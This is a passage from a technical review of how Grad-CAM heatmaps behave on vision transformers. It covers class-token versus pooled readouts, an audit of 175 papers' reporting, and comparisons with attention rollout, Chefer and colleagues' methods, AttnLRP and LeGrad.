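With several heads, Grad-CAM can also get the sign of a contribution wrong. This can't happen with one head, because attention weights are never negative. Suppose one head attends only to the first of two patches and computes evidence of 2 for both, while another attends only to the second patch and computes evidence of −1 for both. The first patch contributes 2 and the second −1. Grad-CAM gives each patch 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the second patch appears as bright as the first even though it counted against the class.

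The simplified block also held the attention weights fixed. In the real model, changing a patch token changes its key, and therefore how much attention it gets. For one head, the full gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_i} = a_i\,\big(u + (e_i - \bar{e})\,r\big)$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average class evidence of all tokens, weighted by attention, and *r* is the direction in which a token would have to change to attract more attention. Extra attention for a patch raises the score if its evidence is above this average and lowers the score if it is below.

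This path through the keys almost vanishes from Grad-CAM. In the two-patch example, the average evidence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The factors in front of *r* are 0.9 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.18 for the first patch and 0.1 × (3 − 1.2) = 0.18 for the second, so they cancel when Grad-CAM averages the gradients. The factors always sum to zero over all tokens, because attention weights sum to 1 and a gain for one token is a loss for the others. If the user leaves the class token out of the average, only its own term is left uncancelled. The same is true within each head, so the channel weights contain almost no information about how more attention to one patch means less for the others.

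The patches in the last block also can't account for the whole score. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) points out that the class token gathers information from the patches repeatedly as it passes through the network. Whatever it gathered in the first 11 blocks reaches the classifier without going through the last attention step, because each block adds its result to the token's previous vector. Suppose the class token enters the last block with a score of 5, the last attention step adds 1.2, and nothing later changes the total. A perfect heatmap at this layer would divide the 1.2 among the patches and leave the other 5 unexplained.

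An earlier target layer would include more of these routes. In Wall and colleagues' example, a single photograph of a terrier, the intermediate layers often gave more plausible heatmaps than the last layer, though plausible heatmaps aren't necessarily faithful.

### A flat transformer that pools its patch tokens

The flat grid causes none of these problems. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tested a version of ViT that averages its patch tokens. It keeps the same 14 by 14 grid, and the derivation for pooled convolutional networks nearly applies to it. When a linear classifier follows the pooling, every patch again has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the gradients. Karjauv notes that CAM therefore works on a pooled ViT as it does on a convolutional network, without changing the model or training it further.

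The derivation holds only approximately when the target layer comes before the final normalisation, because each token has its own scaling factor and the gradients therefore differ from patch to patch. If the model normalises each patch token and then averages them, the weights are exact as long as the target layer is the normalised tokens.

Some models average first and normalise afterwards. *Getting 768 feature embedding from ViT*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, contains code for a ViT that does this, replacing the usual final normalisation with a new one for the pooled vector. The gradient is still the same at every patch, because the score depends on the patches only through their average. But the cells of the heatmap are no longer shares of the score. Doubling all the patch tokens doubles their average, and the normalisation undoes this, so the score stays the same. The cells therefore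 sum to zero before the ReLU, whatever the class score is. They only rank the patches by how much each one raises or lowers the score.

A classifier with several layers has a similar effect. If the classifier comes after the pooling, Grad-CAM's averaging is harmless, but the map's cells no longer add up to the class score.

### Which models pool

Models called ViT-B/16 can have different readouts. The original uses a class token, and so do most of the well-known flat models pretrained on large image collections. Karjauv lists the class token as the pretraining readout for the ViT versions of CLIP, MAE, BEiT-3 and all three generations of DINO.

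Some vision transformers classify from a class token, while others pool their patch tokens. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists T2T-ViT and CeiT as models with a class token and CPVT as one that pools. CPVT, a flat transformer, became more accurate when its developers replaced the class token with pooling. According to EIR's *Image Models* documentation, the BEiT model in the image-model library timm pools by default. The ViT in the MMPretrain library outputs the class token by default but can output the averaged patch tokens instead.

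The readout can also change after pretraining. Karjauv froze several encoders pretrained with a class token and trained new linear classifiers on their pooled patch tokens. Grad-CAM depends on the final classifier's readout, so a user has to check the model's code or settings.

### Comparing the two readouts

The cleanest test would be to train the same flat transformer twice, once with a class token and once with pooling, and compare the Grad-CAM heatmaps. Karjauv's experiments are similar in some respects, but they apply the classifier directly to the final patch tokens and don't use Grad-CAM. The table shows how often the classifier's top prediction was correct on ImageNet validation images, both for the whole image and for the cells of the final grid that overlapped the object's bounding box.

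| Model | Readout | Whole image | Cells on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pooled, one linear layer | 70.5% | 52.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Pooled, three layers | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| ViT-S/32 | Pooled, one linear layer | 70.3% | 49.7% |
| ViT-S/32 | Pooled, three layers | 70.1% | 47.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class token | 75.7% | 72.7% |

ViT-B/16, which has a class token, has the highest score, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the readout because the two ViTs differ in other ways. ViT-S/32 is smaller and has patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and Karjauv trained it from scratch, while ViT-B/16 was pretrained.

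The 72.7% also shows that the patch tokens contain enough information about the class for the classifier to label most cells on the object correctly, even though their gradient is zero and the classifier never received them during training. One likely reason is that the last block processes patch tokens and the class token with the same weights, so similar content ends up in a similar form.

A heatmap made from these tokens can therefore look convincing even though the tokens had no influence on the score. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes one such heatmap for ViT encoders, called Token-CAM. It multiplies the final, normalised patch tokens by the classifier's weights and needs no gradients. This is exact in a model that pools those tokens, but in a model with a class token it shows where the classifier would detect the class if it were applied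 to the patch tokens, which may differ from what produced the score.

Much the same happens if a user keeps the last block's output as the target layer but takes the channel weights from the class token's gradient, as Wall and colleagues also did. That gradient isn't zero, so the heatmap isn't blank, but it still highlights patch tokens that the classifier didn't use. *LeGrad* (2024) compared Grad-CAM on a ViT-B with and without the class token in the gradient computation and found that including it improved the scores only marginally.

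As in convolutional networks, exact weights don't guarantee good localisation. Karjauv trained a pooled ViT-S/32 on artificial images of three to five geometric figures, each image labelled with only one of its figures, chosen at random. After 32 rounds of training, the classifier correctly identified a visible figure in 63% of the cells that contained one. This fell to 35.5% after 74 rounds, although the readout was the same throughout.

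The frozen encoders differed even more. Karjauv put a pooled linear classifier on each and measured how often the cells on an object got the right class in MS-COCO, a set of photographs with several objects each. The rate was 16.1% for the first DINO and 77.9% for DINOv3, although their accuracy on whole images was similar, at 44.2% and 47.7%. Both were ViT-B/16 models with the same 14 by 14 grid and the same type of classifier, so the difference must come from what pretraining put into the patch tokens.

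## How 175 papers applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers

On a ViT, the target layer and the handling of the class token can determine whether a Grad-CAM heatmap is blank. To see how often published papers report these details, Wall and colleagues read 175 that used Grad-CAM on vision transformers. Most did not fully describe how they had adapted the method.

### Choosing the papers

On 17 April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2021 that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from three freely available collections: the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the journal IEEE Access, and the CVF repository, which holds papers from major computer vision conferences. This left about 550 candidates. Some mentioned Grad-CAM but never applied it to a transformer, so the team screened the candidates by hand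 and kept 175. They also included a few papers from elsewhere whose version of the method a surveyed paper relied on.

The search term "Grad-CAM" also covered relatives such as Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, and "ViT" also covered Swin and models that combine images with text. For each paper, the team recorded the venue, year, task, type of model, purpose of the heatmaps, the earlier work it cited for the method and how much detail it gave.

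### Six places to take a map from

Wall and colleagues list six arrays in a transformer block that could serve as Grad-CAM's feature map. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16, which has 196 patch tokens, one class token and 12 attention heads.

| Array | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first normalisation | 197 × 768 | Tokens about to enter self-attention |
| Attention weights | 197 × 197 per head | How much each token takes from every other |
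| Output of each head | 197 × 64 per head | Averages of the values under those weights |
| Output of the second normalisation | 197 × 768 | Tokens about to enter the MLP |
| Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 | What the MLP adds to each token |
| Output of the block | 197 × 768 | Tokens passed on to the next block |

Four of the six arrays have the same shape, so the same code runs on all four. The attention weights need different treatment because they have no channels. A common solution is to take only the class token's row from each head and treat the 12 heads as 12 channels.

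In every block except the first, the first normalisation contains information about relations between patches, because the tokens have already been through self-attention in earlier blocks. By the last block of ViT-B/16, they have exchanged information 11 times. Wall and colleagues describe this normalisation as containing no such information because it comes before self-attention, but that is true only in the first block.

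The user must also choose whose gradients to use. If $F_{ik}$ is entry *k* of token *i* in the chosen array, the weight of channel *k* can be either of these:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}} \qquad\qquad \hat{\alpha}_k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{\text{class},\,k}}$$

The left-hand version computes the weights by averaging the gradient over the patch tokens, as Grad-CAM does over the cells of a convolutional map. The right-hand version uses only the class token's gradient. Both then apply the weights to the patch tokens.

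For arrays that have a separate part for each head, the user also has to combine the heads. One can add up their results and then set negative values to zero, or set negative values to zero in each head and then add. Suppose two heads give these results for two patches:

| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Add, then ReLU | ReLU, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

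Patch B is brighter if the heads are added first, and patch A is brighter if the ReLU comes first.

ViT-B/16 has 144 possible maps for one image and class, from 12 blocks, six arrays and two kinds of weight. Attention from the class token, without gradients, adds another 12, and the different ways of combining heads add more. A few of these maps are blank, but Wall and colleagues count "well over 100" plausible ones. Of the maps they made from a photograph of a terrier, some mainly highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

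So "we used Grad-CAM on a ViT" could describe several different heatmaps. Authors can choose the most convincing one, perhaps without meaning to, and readers can't tell which one they chose.

Of the 175 papers, 54 used models that combine images and text, which add further choices. In many of these models, each word attends to the image patches, so each word has its own heatmap. The gradient may also start from a score for how well the text matches the image, instead of a class score. A heatmap for the word "dog" in a caption therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a heatmap for the class "dog".

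### What the papers cited

Wall and colleagues sorted the papers by the source they gave for their version of Grad-CAM.

| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Own justification, or a transformer version they said they used | 26 | 15% |
| A transformer version, without saying they used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the software library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 | 10% |
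| None | 13 | 7% |

These figures measure how well the papers documented their heatmaps, and a poorly documented heatmap can still be good. The 17 papers that cited only the library may have followed its usual recipe of targeting the first normalisation layer, and so used a better target layer than some papers with longer explanations.

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own distinct version of Grad-CAM and 13 reused an existing one. Eight of those that reused a version followed ALBEF (a model for images and text), three followed Chefer and colleagues, and the remaining two each followed a different version. Six of the 13 distinct versions work on token features and seven on attention weights. Five of these 13 papers don't specify exactly which array they use, even though they are among the best documented in the audit.

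Some of these versions also change the formula. Ming and colleagues, who use heatmaps to choose which patches to alter in an attack on a model, multiply each activation by its own gradient, much as HiResCAM does. Xue and colleagues classify lung nodules with a model called SE-ViT and average the gradients within each token instead of across tokens. This gives one weight per patch where Grad-CAM has one per channel:

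$$w_x = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_x w_x A^x\Big)$$

Here $A^x$ is the vector for patch *x*, and *d* is its length. As written, the formula sums over patches, which leaves one number per channel and no positions, so the result can't be drawn as a heatmap without a further step. Wall and colleagues note that the SE-ViT paper doesn't explain in detail how the result becomes an image.

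Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations. A bad heatmap in these papers may mislead readers, but it doesn't change the other results. It can change the results of the remaining 40 papers, because 23 used the heatmaps as part of a method, for example to produce a first outline of an object, and 17 used them for measurement or evaluation.

### Limits and recommendations

The audit searched only three collections, which left out most medical journals and other specialist venues, where researchers often use heatmaps to support claims about what a model has learned. A keyword search also misses papers that describe the method in other words. When a paper was unclear, the team had to infer what was done, and they acknowledge that some of their classifications are debatable.

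Wall and colleagues did not test whether any version of Grad-CAM is more faithful than another, or rank the versions. Their data are also insufficient to determine whether Grad-CAM works better on hierarchical transformers than on flat ones, because they label only a handful of models as Swin and don't record whether a model classifies from a class token or from pooled patch tokens.

They ask authors to report:

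- which array and which block the heatmap comes from
- how the tokens become a grid again, including what happens to the class token
- which score the gradient starts from, and whether it is taken before or after the softmax
- what the method averages or adds up, including how it combines heads

They also want authors to choose an array that fits their claim. For example, authors who say a heatmap locates evidence in the image should use an array whose entries still correspond to image regions. Authors can cite another work instead of giving the full description only if that work defines these steps and they say how closely they followed it.

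The readout belongs on this list too. Wall and colleagues mention that many models have no class token and may need a different way of averaging, but their main recommendations don't include stating the readout. Unless a paper states it, readers can't tell whether a heatmap from the last MLP should be blank. Two studies from outside the audit show why the readout matters.

### A recipe from a pneumonia study

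*Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (Shahi and Bagale, 2025) trained seven models to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. Six were convolutional networks and the seventh was ViT-B/16, and all had been pretrained on ImageNet. The dataset had 1,583 normal X-rays and 4,273 with pneumonia. Some patients appeared in both the original training and test sets, so Shahi and Bagale divided the images again by patient. Test accuracy ranged from 96% to 98%.

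Shahi and Bagale's training images had labels but no outlines of the diseased areas, and they used Grad-CAM to locate the disease. For ViT-B/16, they took the output of the last linear layer in the last block's MLP and averaged the gradients over the patch tokens, "excluding the class token". If the classifier uses only the class token, all of these gradients are zero and the heatmap is blank.

Shahi and Bagale gave all seven models the same new classification head, made of fully connected layers with normalisation, ReLU and dropout. They don't state whether this head receives the ViT's class token or an average of its patch tokens, and the recipe would work with the average.

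The paper's results show that not all of the heatmaps were blank. The paper reports a Lung Attention Ratio, which measures how much a heatmap concentrates within a coarse outline of the lungs. The table gives the average ratio for three of the models on a subset of the test images.

| Model | Normal | Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.547 | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 0.553 | 0.693 | 0.584 |
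| ViT-B/16 | 0.172 | 0.605 | 0.381 |

A blank heatmap has no intensity inside the lungs or anywhere else, so it could not produce a ratio of 0.605. Either the classifier used the patch tokens, or the code differed from the written formula, perhaps by leaving the class token in the average. Shahi and Bagale also mention "token activation visualization", which could mean some of the ViT images show activations without gradient weights.

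In a model that classifies from the class token, leaving that token in the average can turn a blank heatmap into a plausible one, and the difference can be a single line of code. The average at this layer would contain 196 zeros and the class token's gradient, so each channel weight would be that gradient divided by 197. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes the 197, and the result looks exactly like a map made with the class token's gradient alone.

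The ratios are weak evidence about localisation because they measure whether a heatmap falls on the lungs, not whether it falls on the diseased part. ResNet-18 was one of the two most accurate models, yet its heatmaps concentrated less on the lungs in bacterial pneumonia than in normal X-rays. Shahi and Bagale conclude that the heatmaps confirm a focus on the relevant opacities, but the ratios don't show this, even for the convolutional networks, where it is clear how Grad-CAM was applied.

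### A recipe from a study of model size

Cedro and Chlebus asked whether larger models produce better heatmaps. Their 11 models ranged from a DenseNet-121 with 6.9 million parameters to a ViT-L/16 with 303 million. They trained seven ResNets and DenseNets from scratch and started the other four models, including both ViTs, from pretrained weights. Each model learned a yes-or-no task on each of the three image sets. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested 200 images each time.

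Besides Grad-CAM, the researchers used three methods that compute gradients for individual pixels. They also used feature permutation, which swaps patches between images and records how the output changes. They scored each heatmap with two measures. The first is the share of the heatmap's brightest pixels that fall inside the marked region. The second, a new measure called Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the share of positive intensity inside the region and the share of negative intensity outside it.

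They then compared sizes within each family of models. Three families, three sets of images, five methods and two scores made 90 statistical tests.

| Result | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference between sizes | 48 | 53% |
| Significant, and a smaller model matched or beat the largest | 31 | 34% |
| Significant, and the largest model scored highest | 11 | 12% |

Most of the significant differences were small, and Cedro and Chlebus conclude that larger models don't reliably give better heatmaps. Their evidence is weakest for collapsed lungs. The marked regions there are tiny, and almost none of each model's brightest heatmap pixels fell inside them, which leaves little room for model size to matter.

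Cedro and Chlebus used the second normalisation layer of the last block as the target layer for the two ViTs. They say this follows the common practice of targeting "a normalization layer in the last block", but that description also fits the first normalisation layer, and only the first avoids the zero gradient in a model with a class token. They fitted new classifiers to the pretrained ViTs and don't state what input these classifiers take or whether the class token stayed in the average.

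Dual-Polarity Precision gives a way to check for blank heatmaps. Grad-CAM's ReLU removes all negative values, so a Grad-CAM heatmap's score is half the fraction of its intensity that falls inside the region. A blank heatmap scores 0, and an evenly bright one scores half the fraction of the image that the region covers.

| Images | Blank map | Even map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
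|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0 | 9.1% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Pets | 0 | 14.9% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

By this measure too, the ViT heatmaps were hardly better than chance, though they were not all blank. They did depend on the network's weights. When Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers of ViT-B/16, the correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to about 0.3 in absolute value. Shuffling the pixels may have seemed to have no effect only because the heatmaps were faint, since the distance between two faint maps is small even if their patterns differ.

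Results from the other methods make the target layer a more likely cause of the gap between the two models. On the pet photographs, the simplest pixel-gradient method put 34.3% of the brightest pixels inside the region for ViT-B/16 and 36.7% for the pretrained ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM put 31.3% and 45.8% there. The large gap appeared only with Grad-CAM, whose setup is in doubt. However, a pooled readout with patch tokens that locate objects badly could produce the same pattern.

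The main conclusion about model size hardly depends on how the readout and averaging were done, because only six of the 90 tests compared Grad-CAM on the two ViTs. Without those six, the largest model would have scored highest in at most 11 of 84 tests, or 13%. These details matter more for comparisons between ViTs and convolutional networks. Until they are known, the low Grad-CAM scores of these ViTs can't count as evidence against flat transformers.

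## The 2021 segmentation test: Grad-CAM against methods made for transformers

One early comparison helped give Grad-CAM a poor reputation on ViT. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) tested six ways of making heatmaps for ViT-B/16 in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. Grad-CAM came second to last in locating objects. Later studies reused the paper's version of Grad-CAM, which takes attention weights as its feature map. The usual version in pytorch-grad-cam takes patch tokens instead, so the two can give quite different heatmaps.

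### The scores

To measure localisation, Chefer and colleagues used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. They counted every heatmap pixel brighter than the heatmap's average as part of the object. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well this region overlaps the true outline, dividing their shared area by their combined area. Mean average precision (mAP) compares the heatmap with the outline without a fixed threshold.

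To measure faithfulness, they masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and recorded the model's accuracy. They did this once starting with the brightest pixels, as in the deletion test, and once starting with the dimmest. The last two columns give the area under each accuracy curve, in percent.

| Method | mIoU | mAP | Brightest first (lower is better) | Dimmest first (higher is better) |
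|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 62.0 | 86.0 | 17.0 | 54.2 |
| Partial LRP | 57.9 | 84.7 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Attention rollout | 55.4 | 84.8 | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Raw attention | 46.4 | 80.2 | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.8 | 71.6 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| LRP | 32.9 | 55.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 |

Raw attention consists of the class token's attention weights in the last block. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards through the network. Partial LRP uses LRP only to weight the attention heads of the last block.

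Grad-CAM did badly on both kinds of test. A random pixel ranking would give about the same area in both masking orders. Grad-CAM's two areas differ by only 7.5 points, compared with 33 for rollout and 37 for the new method.

### Attention rollout

Raw attention shows only where the class token looked in the last block. By then, each patch token also contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace this information back to the input. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of block *l*, averaged over the heads. Each row holds the weights that one token gives to all the others. Rollout mixes each matrix with the identity matrix *I* and multiplies the results:

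$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad\qquad \text{Rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the old content that each token keeps. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final product.

Take a model with two blocks, a class token and two patches. In the first block, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second block, the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. These are the rows after mixing with the identity matrix:

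| Row | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, class token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Block 1, patch 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block 1, patch 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Block 2, class token | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rollout, class token | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Patch 1 gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Patch 2 gets 0.1 directly and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through patch 1, for a total of 0.3. Raw attention would make patch 1 four times as bright as patch 2, but rollout makes patch 2 brighter.

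Rollout doesn't use the class score, so for a picture of a dog and a cat it draws the same heatmap for both classes. This matters little on ImageNet, where most pictures show one main object and a map of whatever stands out will usually cover it. When Chefer and colleagues tried pictures with two objects, Grad-CAM was the only existing method whose heatmap changed with the class, although they didn't find its maps convincing.

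Rollout also leaves out the values that attention averages, the MLPs, and the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Abnar and Zuidema warned about its simplifying assumptions and tested it only on text. In a small model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, they replaced each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with raw attention from the last layer. On a larger model for judging sentiment, they compared both methods with input gradients, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the tokens change.

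Rollout doesn't work directly on Swin, which has no class token and so no row to display. Swin's attention works within local windows, so no attention matrix covers the whole image. When Swin merges patches, its grid shrinks from 56 by 56 tokens (3,136) to 28 by 28 (784). The attention matrices before and after that step have different sizes, so one can't simply multiply them.

One could extend rollout to Swin by setting the missing weights to zero, adding a matrix for each merging step and averaging the rows at the end, but that would be a new method. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists rollout as undefined on Swin and on four other transformers that depart from the original ViT design. Grad-CAM can therefore be compared with rollout on ViT but not on Swin.

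### Making rollout depend on the class

Chefer and colleagues kept rollout's chain of matrices but changed what goes into them. For every attention weight in every block, their method computes the gradient of the class score and a relevance, which is the share of the score that LRP assigns to that weight. It multiplies the two numbers, discards negative products, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix:

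$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\Big(\big(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot R^{(l)}\big)^+\Big)$$

Here $\nabla A^{(l)}$ holds the gradients, $R^{(l)}$ holds the relevances, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and + sets negative values to zero. Multiplying these matrices across the blocks and reading the class token's row gives a heatmap for one class.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) simplified their method in a second paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, by dropping the relevances and multiplying each gradient by the attention weight itself. The simplified last block with one head shows why this makes sense. In that block, patch *i* contributes its attention weight times its class evidence, $a_i e_i$, to the score. If $a_i$ rises slightly, the score rises $e_i$ times as much, so the gradient at $a_i$ is $e_i$. Multiplying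 this gradient by $a_i$ gives exactly the patch's contribution.

### What the Grad-CAM baseline averaged

The Grad-CAM baseline started from the same attention weights. Chefer and colleagues took the class token's row from the last block's attention matrix, removed the token's attention to itself and treated the 12 heads as channels. Wall and colleagues list this as one option, and Chefer and colleagues described it as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. They noted the zero gradients at the last block's output, but did not report scores for the output of that block's first normalisation, which avoids this problem.

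If $a_i^m$ is the attention that head *m* gives to patch *i*, and $e_i^m$ is the patch's class evidence in that head, the baseline computes

$$L^c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \Big(\frac{1}{196}\sum_j e_j^m\Big)\,a_i^m\Big)$$

Grad-CAM on patch tokens keeps each patch's evidence and averages away its attention weight. This baseline keeps the attention weight and averages away the evidence. With one head and two patches whose class evidence is 1 and 3, the results are:

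| Attention weights | Contributions | Grad-CAM on patch tokens | Grad-CAM on attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.2 and 0.8 |

Only the attention version ranks the patches correctly in the first row, and only the patch-token version does in the second, so a bad score for one version is weak evidence about the other.

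The attention version also handles small objects poorly, because the average counts every background patch as much as a patch on the object. Suppose an object fills one of four patches, with class evidence of 3, and the other three patches each have evidence of −1. A head puts 0.7 of its attention on the object and 0.1 on each other patch. It adds 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8 to the score, but the average evidence is zero, so the head gets zero weight and adds nothing to the heatmap. If the background evidence were slightly more negative, the head would get a negative weight and darken the object.

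The scores fit this explanation. Raw attention, which uses the same block without gradients, reached an mIoU of 46.4, so adding the averaged gradients made the heatmap worse. Chefer and colleagues' own method reached 59.9 using only the last block, almost as high as with all 12 blocks. So the last block contained enough information for a good heatmap, and the baseline lost much of it by averaging. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of averaging, because their method also replaces attention weights with relevances.

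The 2021 test shows that Grad-CAM on the last block's attention weights works poorly for a ViT-B/16 with a class token. It did not include Grad-CAM on patch tokens, a ViT with a pooled readout or a hierarchical transformer, so it can't show that flat grids cause the poor results.

### AttnLRP and the same baseline

The attention version of Grad-CAM did badly again three years later, in *AttnLRP* (2024). Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues took this baseline from the first Chefer paper and compared it with their own method on ViT-B/16. They scored each method by the area between two curves, one for masking the least relevant parts first and the other for masking the most relevant parts first. A higher score is better.

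| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Chefer and colleagues' second method | 2.60 |
| Earlier LRP for transformers, standard linear rule | 2.53 |
| Earlier LRP for transformers, noise-reducing linear rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 |

Grad-CAM was hardly better than chance here. This repeats the 2021 finding with another metric, but adds no evidence about Grad-CAM on patch tokens.

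AttnLRP starts from the class score and passes it back layer by layer as relevance. At a linear layer, each input gets a share of the output's relevance in proportion to what it added to the output. If an output of 3 is the sum of 2 and 1, the inputs get two thirds and one third of its relevance. Normalisation layers pass relevance back unchanged.

Attention needs two more rules, because it multiplies attention weights by values and computes the weights with a softmax. For a product, each factor gets half the relevance. In the example with contributions of 0.9 and 0.3, the first patch's attention weight and value get 0.45 each, and the second patch's get 0.15 each. The halves that go to the attention weights then pass back through the softmax:

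$$R_i^{\text{before}} = x_i\Big(R_i - a_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the patch's attention score before the softmax and $R_i$ is the relevance of its attention weight. Scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. The first patch gets 2.2 × (0.45 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about −0.2, and the second gets 0. The first value is negative because attention to the first patch takes attention away from the second, whose evidence is stronger. Grad-CAM on patch tokens averages out almost all of this effect.

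The two results sum to −0.2, although 0.6 went in. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden constant, because a softmax gives nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. *Revisiting LRP* points out that such methods also fail to give any relevance to the position embeddings.

On ViT-B/16, the softmax rule may matter less than its role in the theory suggests. The earlier LRP method sends no relevance through the softmax, yet adding only the noise-reducing rule for linear layers raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, just 0.13 below AttnLRP.

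AttnLRP has no rule for merging patches, so on Swin its users must use ordinary gradients at those steps. In five hierarchical models, Nishankar and colleagues found that the relevance then either shrank to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still located objects well, so a localisation test would not reveal the error. Their method, HiLRP, lets the relevance pass through by treating merging as a linear layer on concatenated neighbouring tokens.

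They also found that Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT, a hierarchical transformer, so a hierarchy evidently isn't enough to make Grad-CAM work. EfficientViT shrinks its grid as Swin does but replaces softmax attention with a linear operation. In the Pointing Game, Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the object less often than a random point would, while HiLRP scored 0.97.

### Tests with other versions of Grad-CAM

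*LeGrad* compared its method with Grad-CAM computed on patch tokens and, separately, with the attention version, which it called AttentionCAM. The LeGrad method applies the classifier to the averaged tokens of each block and takes the gradient of the resulting score with respect to that block's attention weights. It then discards negative values and averages over the blocks. The test model was a ViT-B/16 trained to match images with text, so the class score measured how well an image fitted a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".

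| Method | ImageNet, mIoU | ImageNet, mAP | OpenImages, mIoU at marked points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 40.6 | 74.5 | 8.8 |
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens | 44.5 | 70.3 | 8.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues' second method | 47.5 | 78.3 | 5.9 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 82.5 | 48.4 |

On the ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored higher than rollout on mIoU but lower on mAP. In 2021 it had scored clearly lower on both. On OpenImages, which has more varied scenes and thousands of classes, Grad-CAM tied with rollout and beat Chefer and colleagues' second method. The OpenImages result favors Grad-CAM somewhat, because the team tried several layers and reported the best. On two larger models Grad-CAM fell behind rollout again, scoring 2.8 against 6.9 and 2.5 against 5.8. LeGrad was far ahead in every case, so the patch-token version of Grad-CAM was competitive with the older methods but not with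 the newest one.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) tested GradCAM+, which combines Grad-CAM maps from several layers. The table gives average precision against object outlines for six flat transformers.

| Model | Random | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues' second method | GradCAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 42.0 | 39.9 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| EVA2-S | 37.7 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
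| BEiT2-L | 39.8 | 42.2 | 47.9 | 53.5 |
| FlexiViT-L | 39.8 | 42.2 | 75.1 | 40.5 |
| CLIP-H | 37.8 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 43.0 |
| DeiT3-H | 37.8 | 34.1 | 66.2 | 60.3 |

GradCAM+ beat rollout on four models and Chefer and colleagues' second method on three. It was also more faithful than AttnLRP in a deletion test on ViT-B, scoring 45.6 against 38.5 (higher is better). Achtibat and colleagues found the opposite order with the attention version.

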